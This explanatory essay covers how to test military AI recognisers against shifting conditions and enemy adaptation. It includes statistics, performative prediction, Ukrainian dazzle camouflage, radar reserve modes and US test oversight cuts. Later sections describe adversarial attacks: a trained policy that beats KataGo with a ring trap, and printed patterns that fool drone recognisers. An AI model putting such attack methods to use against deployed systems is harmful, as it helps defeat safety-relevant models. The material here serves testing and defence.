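Engineers usually choose the held-back examples by shuffling one data set, so the training and test sets have the same mix of places, sensors and weather. The resulting score can overstate how well the model will perform, even in a war that matches the forecast. Suppose a drone films a convoy at 30 frames a second and an engineer shuffles the frames. Almost every test frame then has a near-copy in the training set, so a model that has only memorised the convoy will pass.

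Before a war starts, testers can withhold some existing data from training and test the model on it, choosing data that differs from the rest in the way the war might differ from the forecast.

### Holding out a whole condition

One test removes every example of one condition from the training data. The condition can be a place, a season, a sensor or a vehicle variant. If the images come from five places, the engineer trains the model on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each place has been used once for testing. The worst of the five scores matters as much as the average, because nobody knows which place the battlefield will resemble.

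The weakness a test reveals depends on what is held out. One radar recogniser performed poorly when tested on places it had not seen, and another when tested on unfamiliar variants of the T-72. A test of sensors should include faulty ones as well as new ones. Hodge and colleagues note that inputs can change because a camera blurs, a mounting vibrates more as it wears, or Celsius and Fahrenheit are mixed up.

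The sample size in these tests is the number of conditions, not the number of images. Suppose the five places are chosen at random from all the places where an army might fight, and a recogniser passes at all five. If it would fail at a fraction *p* of all the possible places, the chance of five passes is (1 − p)^5, which is still 5 percent when *p* is 45 percent. Five passes therefore can't rule out failure at nearly half the possible places, however many images come from each test place.

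Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Distribution Shift*, measured how much a change of weather alone can affect a model's performance. The team, which included researchers from West Point and the Department of Defense, used a drone simulator to photograph a simulated city from above. They made six training sets of 1,000 images. One had clear weather, and each of the others had a high level of one effect (snow, dust, maple leaves, rain or fog) and low levels of the rest. They trained one model on each set to find pedestrians, vehicles, vegetation and construction, then tested it on 100 new images of its own weather and on three sets of 1,000 images in which several effects could be strong at once.

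The scores below are F1 scores, 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of a model's detections that are correct and recall R is the share of objects that it detects.

| Training weather | Same weather | Mixed test 1 | Mixed test 2 | Mixed test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Snow | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Dust | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Maple leaves | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
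| Rain | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Fog | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The same-weather test did not show how large the loss would be or which model would lose most. The clear-weather model scored slightly better than the fog model on that test, but only about half as well on the second mixed test, probably because the other five models' training data included at least a little of every effect. Even those five missed about three quarters of the objects on the second mixed test.

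The team also tried learned rules that discard suspicious detections, such as a pedestrian that overlaps a vehicle. On the second mixed test, the rules raised the clear-weather model's precision from 0.16 to 0.54. Its recall did not improve, going from 0.14 to 0.13, because discarding detections cannot recover missed objects. The rules changed nothing for three of the six models.

These numbers come from one simulator and one simulated city, so they don't include any further loss from a real camera or a new place. The team also deliberately did not train a model on all the weather sets together. Someone building a real system would, and its performance would probably drop less.

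### Splitting by time

The second kind of test sorts the data by date, trains the model on the older part and tests it on the newer part. If the data are shuffled instead, the model can learn from examples newer than those it is tested on. For example, if a new family of malicious software appears in June, shuffling puts some of its members in the training set and others in the test set, whereas a defender in May would have had no examples of it.

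Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues (2024) at RAND, a research organisation, examined this problem for the US Air Force in *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*. They studied the detection of computer network intrusions and the identification of malicious software, and found that data sets for both tasks suffer from distribution shift and that the recency of the data mattered as well as its quality. This limits performance, because if only the last six months of records are useful, the training set can't be larger than what was recorded in that time.

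Steier and colleagues recommend dividing a data set into segments to see how performance changes over time. An engineer can train a model on data from one period, test it on each later period, and estimate how fast its accuracy falls. A model that starts at 95 percent accuracy, loses two points a month and has to stay above 85 percent would need complete retraining after five months.

Such an estimate assumes that the next months will resemble the last ones. Peacetime records show only how fast a forecast goes out of date in peacetime, and an opponent who has saved new methods for the first day of a war can make it outdated overnight. Different parts of a forecast also go out of date at different speeds. The shape of a tank's hull changes over years, while a radar operator can change a transmission setting in seconds, so a single shelf life for the whole training set will be wrong for much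 of it.

RAND's other recommendation is to compare old and new data with standard statistical tests such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. This test takes one measured quantity, such as the size of data packets, and finds the largest gap between the share of old values and the share of new values that fall below the same level:

D = max over t of |F_old(t) − F_new(t)|

With 100 values in each sample, D has to exceed about 0.19 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. With 10,000 values in each, the threshold falls to about 0.019, so the test will flag differences too small to affect accuracy. The test can also miss a change in how two quantities vary together, and it cannot detect a change in what the values mean.

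### Testing on data from another source

Both kinds of split can miss a flaw that runs through all the data, because the same team may have collected every image. That team may always centre the vehicle, photograph enemy equipment from the same distance or make the same labelling mistake, and a model can exploit such habits in every place and month. Only data that someone else collected, with different equipment and preferably without talking to the model's builders, will expose the flaw.

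A famous story about tanks illustrates the same point. In the story, Army researchers photograph a forest with and without hidden tanks, train a neural network on a random half of the pictures, and find that it sorts the other half perfectly. The Pentagon then takes its own photographs, and the network does no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to distinguish the weather. Only the Pentagon's photographs revealed this, because the pictures the researchers held back for testing had the same link between tanks and clouds as the ones they used for training.

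The story about the neural network trained to detect tanks is probably not true. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to the early 1990s and finds no primary source for any of them. The versions also contradict each other. In some, the tanks were photographed in sunshine and the empty forest under cloud. In others, the network separates American from Soviet tanks, the episode takes place during the 1991 Gulf War, or the error comes from how the film was developed. The essay traces the story to a question the computer scientist Edward Fredkin probably asked at a conference in the 1960s about whether a network had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

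In 1962 and 1963, the company Philco-Ford researched how to find tanks in aerial photographs. Laveen Kanal, who worked on the project, recalled that the method did well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. The team's processing removed differences in overall brightness, so the network could hardly have failed by relying on brightness, as in the story. A similar story, about a network that used snow to tell wolves from dogs, comes from an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a bad model to see whether people would notice. Models do learn such shortcuts, however. Radar recognisers have identified vehicles from the ground around them, and anyone teaching the subject can use those as examples instead.

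### Estimating error when the mix changes

Sometimes the test set contains the right conditions in the wrong proportions, and arithmetic can correct for that without new tests. Let e(x) be the chance that the model is wrong on input x. Its error in use is the average of e(x) over Q(x), the mix of inputs it will meet there. Multiplying and dividing by P(x), the mix in the test set, gives:

error under Q = Σ Q(x) e(x) = Σ P(x) × [Q(x)/P(x)] × e(x)

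The tester therefore gives each test case a weight of w(x) = Q(x)/P(x), adds up the weights of the cases the model got wrong, and divides by the total number of test cases. Statisticians call this importance weighting. It assumes that only the inputs have changed.

For example, a recogniser might be tested on 1,000 images, 900 of grassland and 100 of snow. It gets 18 of the grassland images wrong (2 percent) and 30 of the snow images (30 percent), for an overall error of 4.8 percent. If planners expect 60 percent of the real images to show snow, each snow image gets a weight of 0.6/0.1 = 6, and each grassland image 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. The corrected error is (18 × 0.44 + 30 × 6)/1,000, or 18.8 percent.

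The correction makes the result less precise, because 100 images now carry most of the weight. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of cases is (Σw)²/Σw², which here gives about 265 instead of 1,000. Heavier weights on those images would reduce it further. The 60 percent figure is also a forecast, so the tester should repeat the calculation for several plausible values.

If the test set has no snow, P(x) is zero for every snowy image and the weight is undefined. Software that computes the weighted average over the remaining cases will still return a normal-looking number, but that number covers only grassland. Without further assumptions, the tester can only say that grassland contributes 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 percentage points of error and snow contributes between 0 and 60, so the total error is between 0.8 and 60.8 percent.

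Real images don't come sorted into grassland and snow, and nobody can write down the probability of a particular picture. In practice, the weights can be estimated by training a second model to tell old images from new ones, using equal numbers of each. If the second model gives an old image x a probability c(x) of being new, that image's weight is c(x)/(1 − c(x)). But if the model separates the two sets perfectly, the weights for old images are all zero, and the old test results contain no usable information about the new conditions.

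### Accuracy without labels

Militaries will often have plenty of new images before anyone has labelled them, but estimating a model's accuracy from unlabelled images requires assumptions about how the data have shifted. Suppose a model classifies a million such images. Its answers could all be right or all be wrong, depending on the correct labels, and the images, answers and confidence scores would be identical in both cases. Any formula that uses only these would give the same estimate in both cases, so it would be off by at least 50 percentage points in one of them.

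Labelled examples from training help a tester estimate accuracy on new data only if the two sets of data are related, and the tester has to assume how they are related. If the tester assumes that only the inputs have changed and that the test set covers them all, importance weighting works. Another option is to assume that the model is still calibrated, so its average confidence equals its accuracy. The calibration assumption failed badly for the Air Force recogniser described earlier.

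When only the proportions of the classes have changed, the new proportions can be estimated from the model's outputs on unlabelled data. Suppose an air defence model correctly identifies 90 percent of missiles but misclassifies 5 percent of friendly aircraft as missiles. If it classifies 12 percent of all objects in the new data as missiles, the true share of missiles, π, satisfies 0.9π + 0.05(1 − π) = 0.12. Missiles therefore make up about 8 percent of the objects, and the model classifies about 95 percent of all objects correctly.

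The same 12 percent could also occur with no missiles in the sky, if a new kind of friendly aircraft had raised the false alarm rate from 5 to 12 percent. Accuracy would then be 88 percent, and every alarm would be false. A tester can't determine from the model's answers alone which of these is true.

Measuring how different the new images look from the training images is also an unreliable way to predict how well a model will do on them. Ngu and colleagues found that, by a standard measure of visual difference, the fog images were among the training images least like the mixed test images. But the model trained on fog scored 0.55 on the first mixed test, close to the best score, while the model trained on clear weather scored 0.31. It is usually worth labelling some of the new images. If analysts check a model's answers on 100 randomly chosen new images, they will know its accuracy to within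 about ten percentage points.

### What 300 clean tests prove

Suppose a recogniser makes no mistakes in 300 independent tests. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^300, which is 5 percent when *p* is about 1 percent. The 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is therefore about 1 percent for the conditions tested.

Now suppose that 20 percent of the inputs in the war come from a condition missing from the tests, and that the recogniser fails on 70 percent of them. Taking the full 1 percent for the rest, the overall failure rate is:

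0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.148

The combined failure rate is about 15 percent, or 15 times the limit that the tests seemed to establish. Running 3,000 tests without a failure, instead of 300, would nearly eliminate the contribution from the tested conditions but leave the total above 14 percent. Testing a few inputs from the missing condition would help far more. With a 70 percent failure rate in that condition, the chance of seeing no failure in ten inputs would be 0.3^10, or about six in a million, and even three inputs would reveal the problem 97 percent of the time.

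A buyer can use the same calculation to limit the share of real inputs that come from untested conditions. Suppose the recogniser fails on 1 percent of inputs in tested conditions and might fail on all of them in untested ones. To keep the overall failure rate below 5 percent, untested conditions may make up no more than about 4 percent of real inputs. That share is a forecast, but intelligence staff can debate it more usefully than the claim that a system is "99 percent reliable".

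### Who does this testing in the United States

American weapons go through developmental and operational testing. Developmental testing checks whether a system meets its technical requirements while engineers are still building it. Operational testing checks whether troops can use the system successfully in realistic conditions. The armed services' own test agencies run the operational tests, and Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 to oversee them independently of the services.

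The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in input can change the output. It also warns that frequent changes to a system make it harder to generalise from any one test, and it advises involving testers early.

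*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), from the Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), allows ordinary test sets to come from the same population as the training data and lets developers see them. It adds an independent test set that testers withhold from developers. This set must share no examples with the others, must include out-of-distribution inputs and should grow over time. The manual is based partly on Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomous weapons. It focuses on models that learn from labelled examples and excludes generative AI.

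Testers following the manual draw the independent set from existing scenarios, such as those the Pentagon writes for defence planning. If the builders based their predicted data on the same scenarios, the test relies on the forecast it should be checking. Testers need to choose, without the builders' help, at least some conditions that the planners consider unlikely.

The office behind the manual shrank less than six months after the manual took effect. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to drop functions that were redundant or not required by statute. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), the office's civilian positions fell from 126, 20 of them vacant, to 30. Hegseth said the change would save $300 million a year and help get the best systems to troops faster.

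Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reviewed the result a year later in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) and concluded that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Remaining staff told the auditors that they had more programmes than before, some in fields they did not know, and that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. The staff had just lost most of their colleagues, which may have affected their views, but GAO also found concrete disruptions. For instance, the end of a support contract interrupted access to test data for about two months. Breaking Defense notes that electronic warfare was among the fields in which expertise ran short, which is a problem for models that depend on radar and radio signals.

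Some of the posts have since returned. GAO's unit-by-unit figures add up to 30 positions in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026, though they show only 89 for May 2025 and so may leave some posts out. The number of programmes under DOT&E's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because some were cancelled or merged. Scanlon (2026) reported in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight, watchdog finds* that only 15 of roughly 110 fast-track programmes were on DOT&E's oversight list in February 2026.

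By the end of July 2026, the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website, according to a letter to Hegseth published by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026). Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, were the letter's lead signatories (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). The letter's signatories asked Hegseth to restore the reports and reverse the cuts, and pointed out that the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires a budget large enough for the office to do its legal duties. The watchdog group POGO has archived copies of the reports.

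More staff would not remove every obstacle to testing. In its fiscal 2025 report, DOT&E called for larger and better connected open-air ranges to test combinations of long-range weapons, unmanned systems and electronic warfare. If no range can reproduce such a battle, even a fully staffed office has to rely partly on simulation.

### Fielding first or testing first

Only use in real conditions supplies data from real conditions. Testers accept this too, and the case for speed starts from it. In the 2026 AI strategy of the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy calls for giving operators AI, collecting their feedback within days and updating systems faster than an enemy can adapt. Its target is to have new commercial models in use within 30 days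 of public release. It lists testing among the possible "blockers" and creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by law. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth calling such barriers "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

RAND's findings lend this some support. If data go stale, a model that spends two years in testing may be out of date by the time it is fielded, and less accurate because of the delay. A long test against an old forecast can also create false confidence. While an army waits for a better model, it keeps relying on its current methods, which may mean a tired analyst monitoring too many screens.

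But learning in use works only if someone discovers the errors. A logistics clerk will soon notice when a model orders the wrong spare part, but after a strike on a distant vehicle, there may be no one to check whether the recogniser identified it correctly. The strategy's measures include speed of deployment, usage and effect on the mission. A recogniser that gives wrong answers with high confidence could score very well on speed and usage, and its effect on the mission would be hard to judge without verified answers.

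Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, cite reports that US Central Command used AI to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign against Iran. At that rate, feedback "within days" arrives after thousands of decisions. Kane and Chaudhry approve of removing old barriers but want the Pentagon to build the capacity to evaluate systems before it deploys them. They argue that rushed testing can slow adoption too, because operators learn to distrust a model whose failures nobody has mapped and then stop using it. They also report that the Pentagon missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects.

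GAO takes a position between the two, recommending that testers be involved from the start, that tests be repeated during development, and that users give feedback continuously. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the 13 recommendations in that earlier review, but Warren and Norcross wrote in August 2026 that it had not yet acted on any of them.

The two sides disagree less about small tests than about long ones. Ten inputs from the right untested condition would have exposed the 70 percent failure rate in the example above, and a test that small fits easily into a 30-day schedule. Testers can also keep a fixed set of held-out conditions and run every new model through it automatically. But small tests need people who know which ten inputs to try and who don't answer to the programme they are testing. Such people are scarce, and the 2025 cuts reduced their number.

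## Allowing for an enemy who reacts

An enemy who learns that a recogniser fails on repainted vehicles has a reason to repaint them, whereas snow is no more likely to fall because the recogniser fails in it. In the earlier example of 300 clean tests, the recogniser failed on 70 percent of inputs from an untested condition, and those inputs made up a fifth of the total. An enemy who can create the untested condition at will can raise that condition's share of inputs towards 100 percent, and the overall failure rate from about 15 percent towards 70.

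Enemies also alter their equipment for reasons unrelated to any model. A crew that welds a cage onto its tank wants to survive a drone's warhead, and the recogniser loses accuracy as a side effect. A better forecast of enemy engineering would help with cages, but it would help less with changes the enemy makes because of the model, since a new model can prompt new changes.

### Choosing between two models

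Suppose a builder can field one of two models. Model A detects 90 percent of plain vehicles and 30 percent of repainted ones. Model B detects 80 percent of plain vehicles and 70 percent of repainted ones. Intelligence staff expect the enemy to repaint 5 percent of its vehicles, so the expected detection rates are:

Model A: 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 30 = 87 percent

Model B: 0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 70 = 79.5 percent

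A looks better by 7.5 points. If the enemy repaints everything, though, B detects 70 percent and A only 30. The two models perform equally well when the enemy repaints 20 percent, so the builder doesn't need an exact forecast, only a judgment about whether the share will stay below that.

Another fault in the 5 percent forecast is that it doesn't depend on which model the builder fields. Repainting takes labour and keeps trucks off the road, so suppose the enemy repaints only if this lowers detection by more than 20 points. Repainting lowers detection by 60 points against A but only 10 against B, so the enemy repaints every vehicle if the builder fields A and none if it fields B.

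| Model in use | Enemy's response | A's detection rate on those vehicles | B's detection rate on those vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Repaints every vehicle | 30% | 70% |
| B | Leaves every vehicle plain | 90% | 80% |

The builder therefore gets 30 percent by fielding A and 80 percent by fielding B. But anyone who later tests both models on the vehicles recorded while B was in use will find that A does ten points better, and may well recommend switching to A. None of those vehicles were repainted, because repainting would not have helped the enemy against B.

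### When the data depend on the model

A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome. A bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, for instance, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, built a mathematical framework for such cases. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once a model with adjustable values θ is in use, and define the performative risk as:

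PR(θ) = E over Z∼D(θ) of ℓ(Z;θ)

Here Z is an input with its correct answer, ℓ is the loss on that example, and E means the average. Ordinary training averages the loss over a fixed distribution P. The performative risk contains θ twice because changing the model changes both its inputs and its answers. If each missed vehicle counts as a loss of 1, the performative risk is 0.7 for A and 0.2 for B.

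The table's other two entries show how each model scores on data that result from deploying the other. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) calls this the decoupled performative risk. Any test on existing data measures something similar, because the enemy was reacting to an older model, or to none, when the data were collected.

The usual response to changing data is to retrain on the latest batch. In symbols, each new model is:

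θ(t+1) = the θ that minimises E over Z∼D(θ(t)) of ℓ(Z;θ)

A model is performatively stable if this step returns the same model. A builder who follows the rule with A and B may never get there. While A is in use, the latest vehicles are all repainted and favour B. Once B is in use, the latest vehicles are plain and favour A. The outcome depends on how much repainting has to achieve before the enemy thinks it worthwhile:

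| Enemy repaints if it lowers detection by more than | Enemy's response | Choosing again on the latest data | Best model to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | Repaints against either model | Settles on B, which detects 70% | B, 70% |
| 20 points | Repaints only against A | Alternates, with an average of 55% | B, 80% |
| 70 points | Never repaints | Settles on A, which detects 90% | A, 90% |

In the middle case the best model is not stable, and a builder who trusts the latest data will keep abandoning it.

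Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

The three symbols have the following meanings:

- ε limits how strongly the data react. If two models differ by a distance *d* in their adjustable values, the data they bring about differ by at most ε*d*. The proof measures the difference in data by the "earth mover's distance", the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other as if both were piles of soil.
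- γ measures how sharply the loss curves upward as the model moves away from its best setting.
- β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the model or the data change.

Retraining settles on a stable model if the enemy reacts weakly to a small change in the model, compared with how firmly the data determine the best model. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is 0.5, seven rounds remove 99 percent of the distance. At 0.9, the same progress can take 44 rounds. At 1 or above, retraining is no longer guaranteed to settle, and Perdomo and colleagues give examples in which it never does.

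The framework also covers opponents who disguise themselves. Such an opponent starts with features x and switches to the x′ that maximizes u(x′,θ) − c(x′,x), the benefit of fooling the model minus the cost of the change. In a simulation of loan applicants, Perdomo and colleagues set the cost to ‖x′ − x‖²/(2ε), so a larger ε makes changes easier. Retraining is therefore less likely to settle when disguise is easy.

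The theorem requires a model to produce the same data every time it is deployed, but an enemy who has met a model once may react differently the second time. It also requires a loss with a single smooth valley, which neural networks don't have. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) adapts the definitions to such networks by letting the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its internal values. A stable model can also perform poorly. If the enemy repaints no matter what the builder does, B is stable but misses 30 percent of vehicles.

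Keeping old data helps. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one settles on a stable model in a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest data alone. Suppose the builder in the middle case compares A and B on every vehicle met so far. The builder then goes back to A in only about one round in five, and average detection rises from 55 to 70 percent, which is still ten points worse than keeping B throughout.

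*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) removes the limit on how strongly the data may react to the model. Its result covers any training procedure whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. No such procedure exists for a straight choice between A and B if the enemy sees each choice before deciding whether to paint. Whatever sequence the builder fields, using one of the two models throughout would have detected at least eight percentage points more of the same vehicles. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) notes that deploying a new model often costs far more than collecting data, and in a war, vehicles that go undetected in each round may also do harm.

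### Altered vehicles in Ukraine

Many of the vehicles in Ukraine no longer look as they did in 2022, mostly because their crews wanted protection from explosives. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes the progression from trucks armoured with logs to cages, nets, spikes and "turtle tanks", which carry a large improvised shell. Elena Davlikanova of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) writes that a model trained on older data may not recognise a tank modified this way as a tank. She gives no test results, but the claim is plausible, because one radar recogniser lost 21 points when it moved from one T-72 to two others, and a cage changes a tank's outline far more than the differences between those T-72s.

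Other alterations do seem to be aimed at software. In 2023 Russia began laying old tyres on the wings of parked bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said a year later that many computer vision models have trouble identifying an aircraft with tyres on top. Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn't* reported in early 2024 that decoy rocket launchers routinely fooled Russian drone crews and that machine vision was even easier to deceive.

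The best-known case is the striped paint on Russian supply trucks. In late May 2026, pro-Russian bloggers on Telegram posted photographs of Ural and Kamaz trucks with white stripes or swirls over dark paint. The Ukrainian outlet Defense Express appears to have published the first press report on 30 May, and Newdick's followed on 1 June. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, gave his much-repeated opinion to Amos Chapple of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (RFE/RL), who published it on 4 June in *Zebra Trucks*. Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* summarizes Chapple's interviews, so its quotations add no independent evidence.

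*Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), from Humphreys's laboratory, RNL, repeats his argument. He says the paint pushes a truck "out of distribution" because the truck no longer resembles the training images. But he says any one pattern would have a "brief shelf life", because Ukrainian developers would retrain the model on thousands of images of painted vehicles. The Russians could then change the pattern, and the cycle would start again. Brave1, Ukraine's state-backed defence technology platform, told RFE/RL that Russia is continuously testing new camouflage and Ukrainian developers are adapting to it. This resembles the alternation between A and B, except that the enemy can bring a new pattern to each round.

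Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, told RFE/RL that paint might fool a recognition model because Russian vehicles often share colours and markings, which the model learns to associate with the vehicle type. A model that relied more on shape would lose less accuracy when the colours changed.

Nobody has published detection rates for the striped trucks, and there are good reasons to doubt that the paint does much. One of the Russian bloggers who reported it thought it unlikely to affect modern algorithms. According to UNITED24 Media, Defense Express pointed out that it would not affect thermal sensors, which respond to heat. RNL's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) notes that remote operators still fly the drones, and an operator who sees a zebra-striped truck will probably recognise it as a truck. Humphreys also had no measurements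 of how quickly Ukraine recovered, and predicted the shelf life from how classifiers work.

Ordinary camouflage may matter more than stripes. Ihor Matviyuk directs Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that builds partly autonomous drones. In an interview that Air Force Times published in 2026, he said that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. He expected it to work well in large offensives, where vehicles move in the open. Matviyuk gave no counts and did not define "capture", so the figure is an experienced drone maker's estimate. It also covers all kinds of concealment, including methods that armies used against human observers long before drones, so it does not measure how far Russia has reacted to AI.

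According to 2024 Pentagon figures repeated in the same article, Project Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent. Weather can therefore reduce accuracy as much as an enemy can, but unlike an enemy, it doesn't adapt when the software is updated.

### Radar modes held back for war

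An enemy can also spoil a forecast by withholding data. Radar signals differ in measurable features such as frequency, pulse length, the interval between pulses and the way the beam sweeps. Military aircraft and ships carry receivers that compare these features with a library of known radars, so the crew can tell whether the radar pointing at them is an airliner's weather radar or a missile battery's. A machine-learning model can do the same job, and the natural training data are peacetime recordings of foreign radars.

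Radar owners know about these recordings, so they keep some settings unused until a war begins. The US military calls these settings wartime reserve modes. Its official dictionary defines them as characteristics and procedures that are useful if an opponent does not know about them beforehand, but that the opponent could exploit or neutralise if it did. The peacetime recordings therefore lack the signals that matter most.

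Collecting more peacetime recordings does not reveal a radar mode that the owner never uses in peacetime. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a certain radar has an unknown mode. If the owner used that mode in 1 percent of transmissions, the chance that 300 independent recordings would all miss it is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. By Bayes' rule, 300 recordings without the mode would lower the analyst's estimate from 50 percent to about 5 percent. But if the owner never uses the mode in peacetime, the recordings will lack it whether or not it exists, so the estimate stays at 50 percent however many the analyst collects.

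A test set from next year's peacetime recordings will also lack reserve modes, so testing on it will not show how a model handles them. When a reserve mode appears, a model with a fixed list of radars may still choose the right one if enough of the signal is unchanged. But it may instead choose a harmless radar, and the crew will then get no warning.

A radar's hardware limits the signals it can send. Its antenna works well only over certain frequencies, and its transmitter has limited power. Engineers can estimate these limits from photographs and known signals, then simulate signals throughout the range the hardware allows. They can then base their forecast on physics instead of guessing which signals the owner will choose. But modern radars can change many settings in software, so the possible signals of one radar may overlap with those of several others. A model trained on the full range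 may then confuse radars that it used to tell apart.

The builder can also add other evidence, such as a radar's location and the other transmissions around it, which may identify a missile battery even if its main signal is new. The model also needs a detector so that it can output "unknown". None of these measures reveals the hidden mode, and the first useful recording of it may come from an aircraft that the radar is helping to attack.

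### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

The board game Go is one of the easiest settings for machine learning. The rules never change, the program knows the exact position of every stone, and it can generate as many practice games as its computers allow. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, trained mainly on games between versions of itself and became far better than any human.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It won more than 97 percent of its games when KataGo was playing at superhuman strength, yet ordinary amateurs could beat it. Its most effective method was to lead KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo rated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it.

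People could copy the method. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, studied it and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help during play. All the moves were legal, and a competent human opponent would have seen the danger. KataGo had rarely met such positions because it trained against copies of itself, which seldom played the moves that lead to them. Its strength was an average over the kinds of opponents it had trained against, so it did not show how the program would do against the most dangerous one.

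Later defences helped, but less than their builders hoped. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three of them. KataGo's developers had added hand-made examples of the ring to its training. The researchers trained another version through repeated rounds against new attackers, and built a third program on a different type of network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, winning roughly 80% to 90% of their games. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring, so the programs had learned to avoid particular versions of it without learning the general danger.

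Fooling a recogniser in war is harder than beating a Go program in some ways and easier in others. The attacking program could play an enormous number of games against a fixed copy of its victim, while an enemy may get only a few chances to test a recogniser unless it captures one. Repainting a truck also takes labour and materials, which a move in Go does not. But an army can do the equivalent of adding new pieces or changing the board, which a Go player cannot. The Go results show that a system with very high average skill can still have a simple, repeatable weakness, but they can't be used to estimate how often an enemy will find one.

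### What reacting costs the enemy

Many published attacks on recognisers would be hard to carry out on a battlefield. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues studied this for RAND in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*. They first attacked a small image classifier digitally, by changing pixels. An attacker who knew everything about the model cut its accuracy from 73 to 8 percent, and one who knew neither its design nor its training data cut it to 18 percent. Keeping the model secret therefore gave little protection in this setting.

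The team then put printed patterns on and around a Jeep outdoors and filmed it from a drone. They had designed the patterns with full knowledge of the recognisers, and in digital tests these attacks had reduced detection almost to zero. In the real footage they worked only at some heights, and they failed above about 100 feet because the camera could not resolve the patterns. The vehicle's owner can't control where the drone flies. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such attacks pose less risk than academic work implies, and that ordinary concealment is often cheaper and more effective.

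A model can recover from a known countermeasure through retraining. In a simulation, bright artificial reflections on vehicles lowered a radar recogniser's mean average precision from 57 to 32 percent. Retraining on images with the reflections raised it to 56 percent. The reflections would also have drawn a human analyst's attention to the vehicles.

One of their calculations is too optimistic. Even if a pattern worked 99 percent of the time, they say, video at 30 frames a second would give a correct identification once in 100 frames, or every 3.3 seconds. This assumes that the errors are spread out over time. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a pattern that works in one will usually work in the next. The model could miss the vehicle for minutes and then identify it many times in a row.

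The study covered attempts to hide objects, left decoys for later work and did not examine the identification of radars. Its most reassuring finding is about patterns calculated to exploit a model, whereas Matviyuk complained about camouflage in general. Nets, branches and cages require no knowledge of the model, and if they are cheaper and work better than calculated patterns, the builder of a recogniser still has to allow for them.

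Striped paint has drawbacks for the side that uses it. Newdick observes that people can spot a striped truck far more easily than a plain one, so the paint makes sense only where no human is likely to be watching, even through a camera. Ukraine could also train drones to hunt for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a France 24 article published by Modern Ghana, includes a warning about such training from Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares in Canada. She says that a model trained too aggressively on one pattern may flag similar shapes, such as a logo on a civilian vehicle. Training drones on the enemy's disguise could therefore lead to attacks on civilians.

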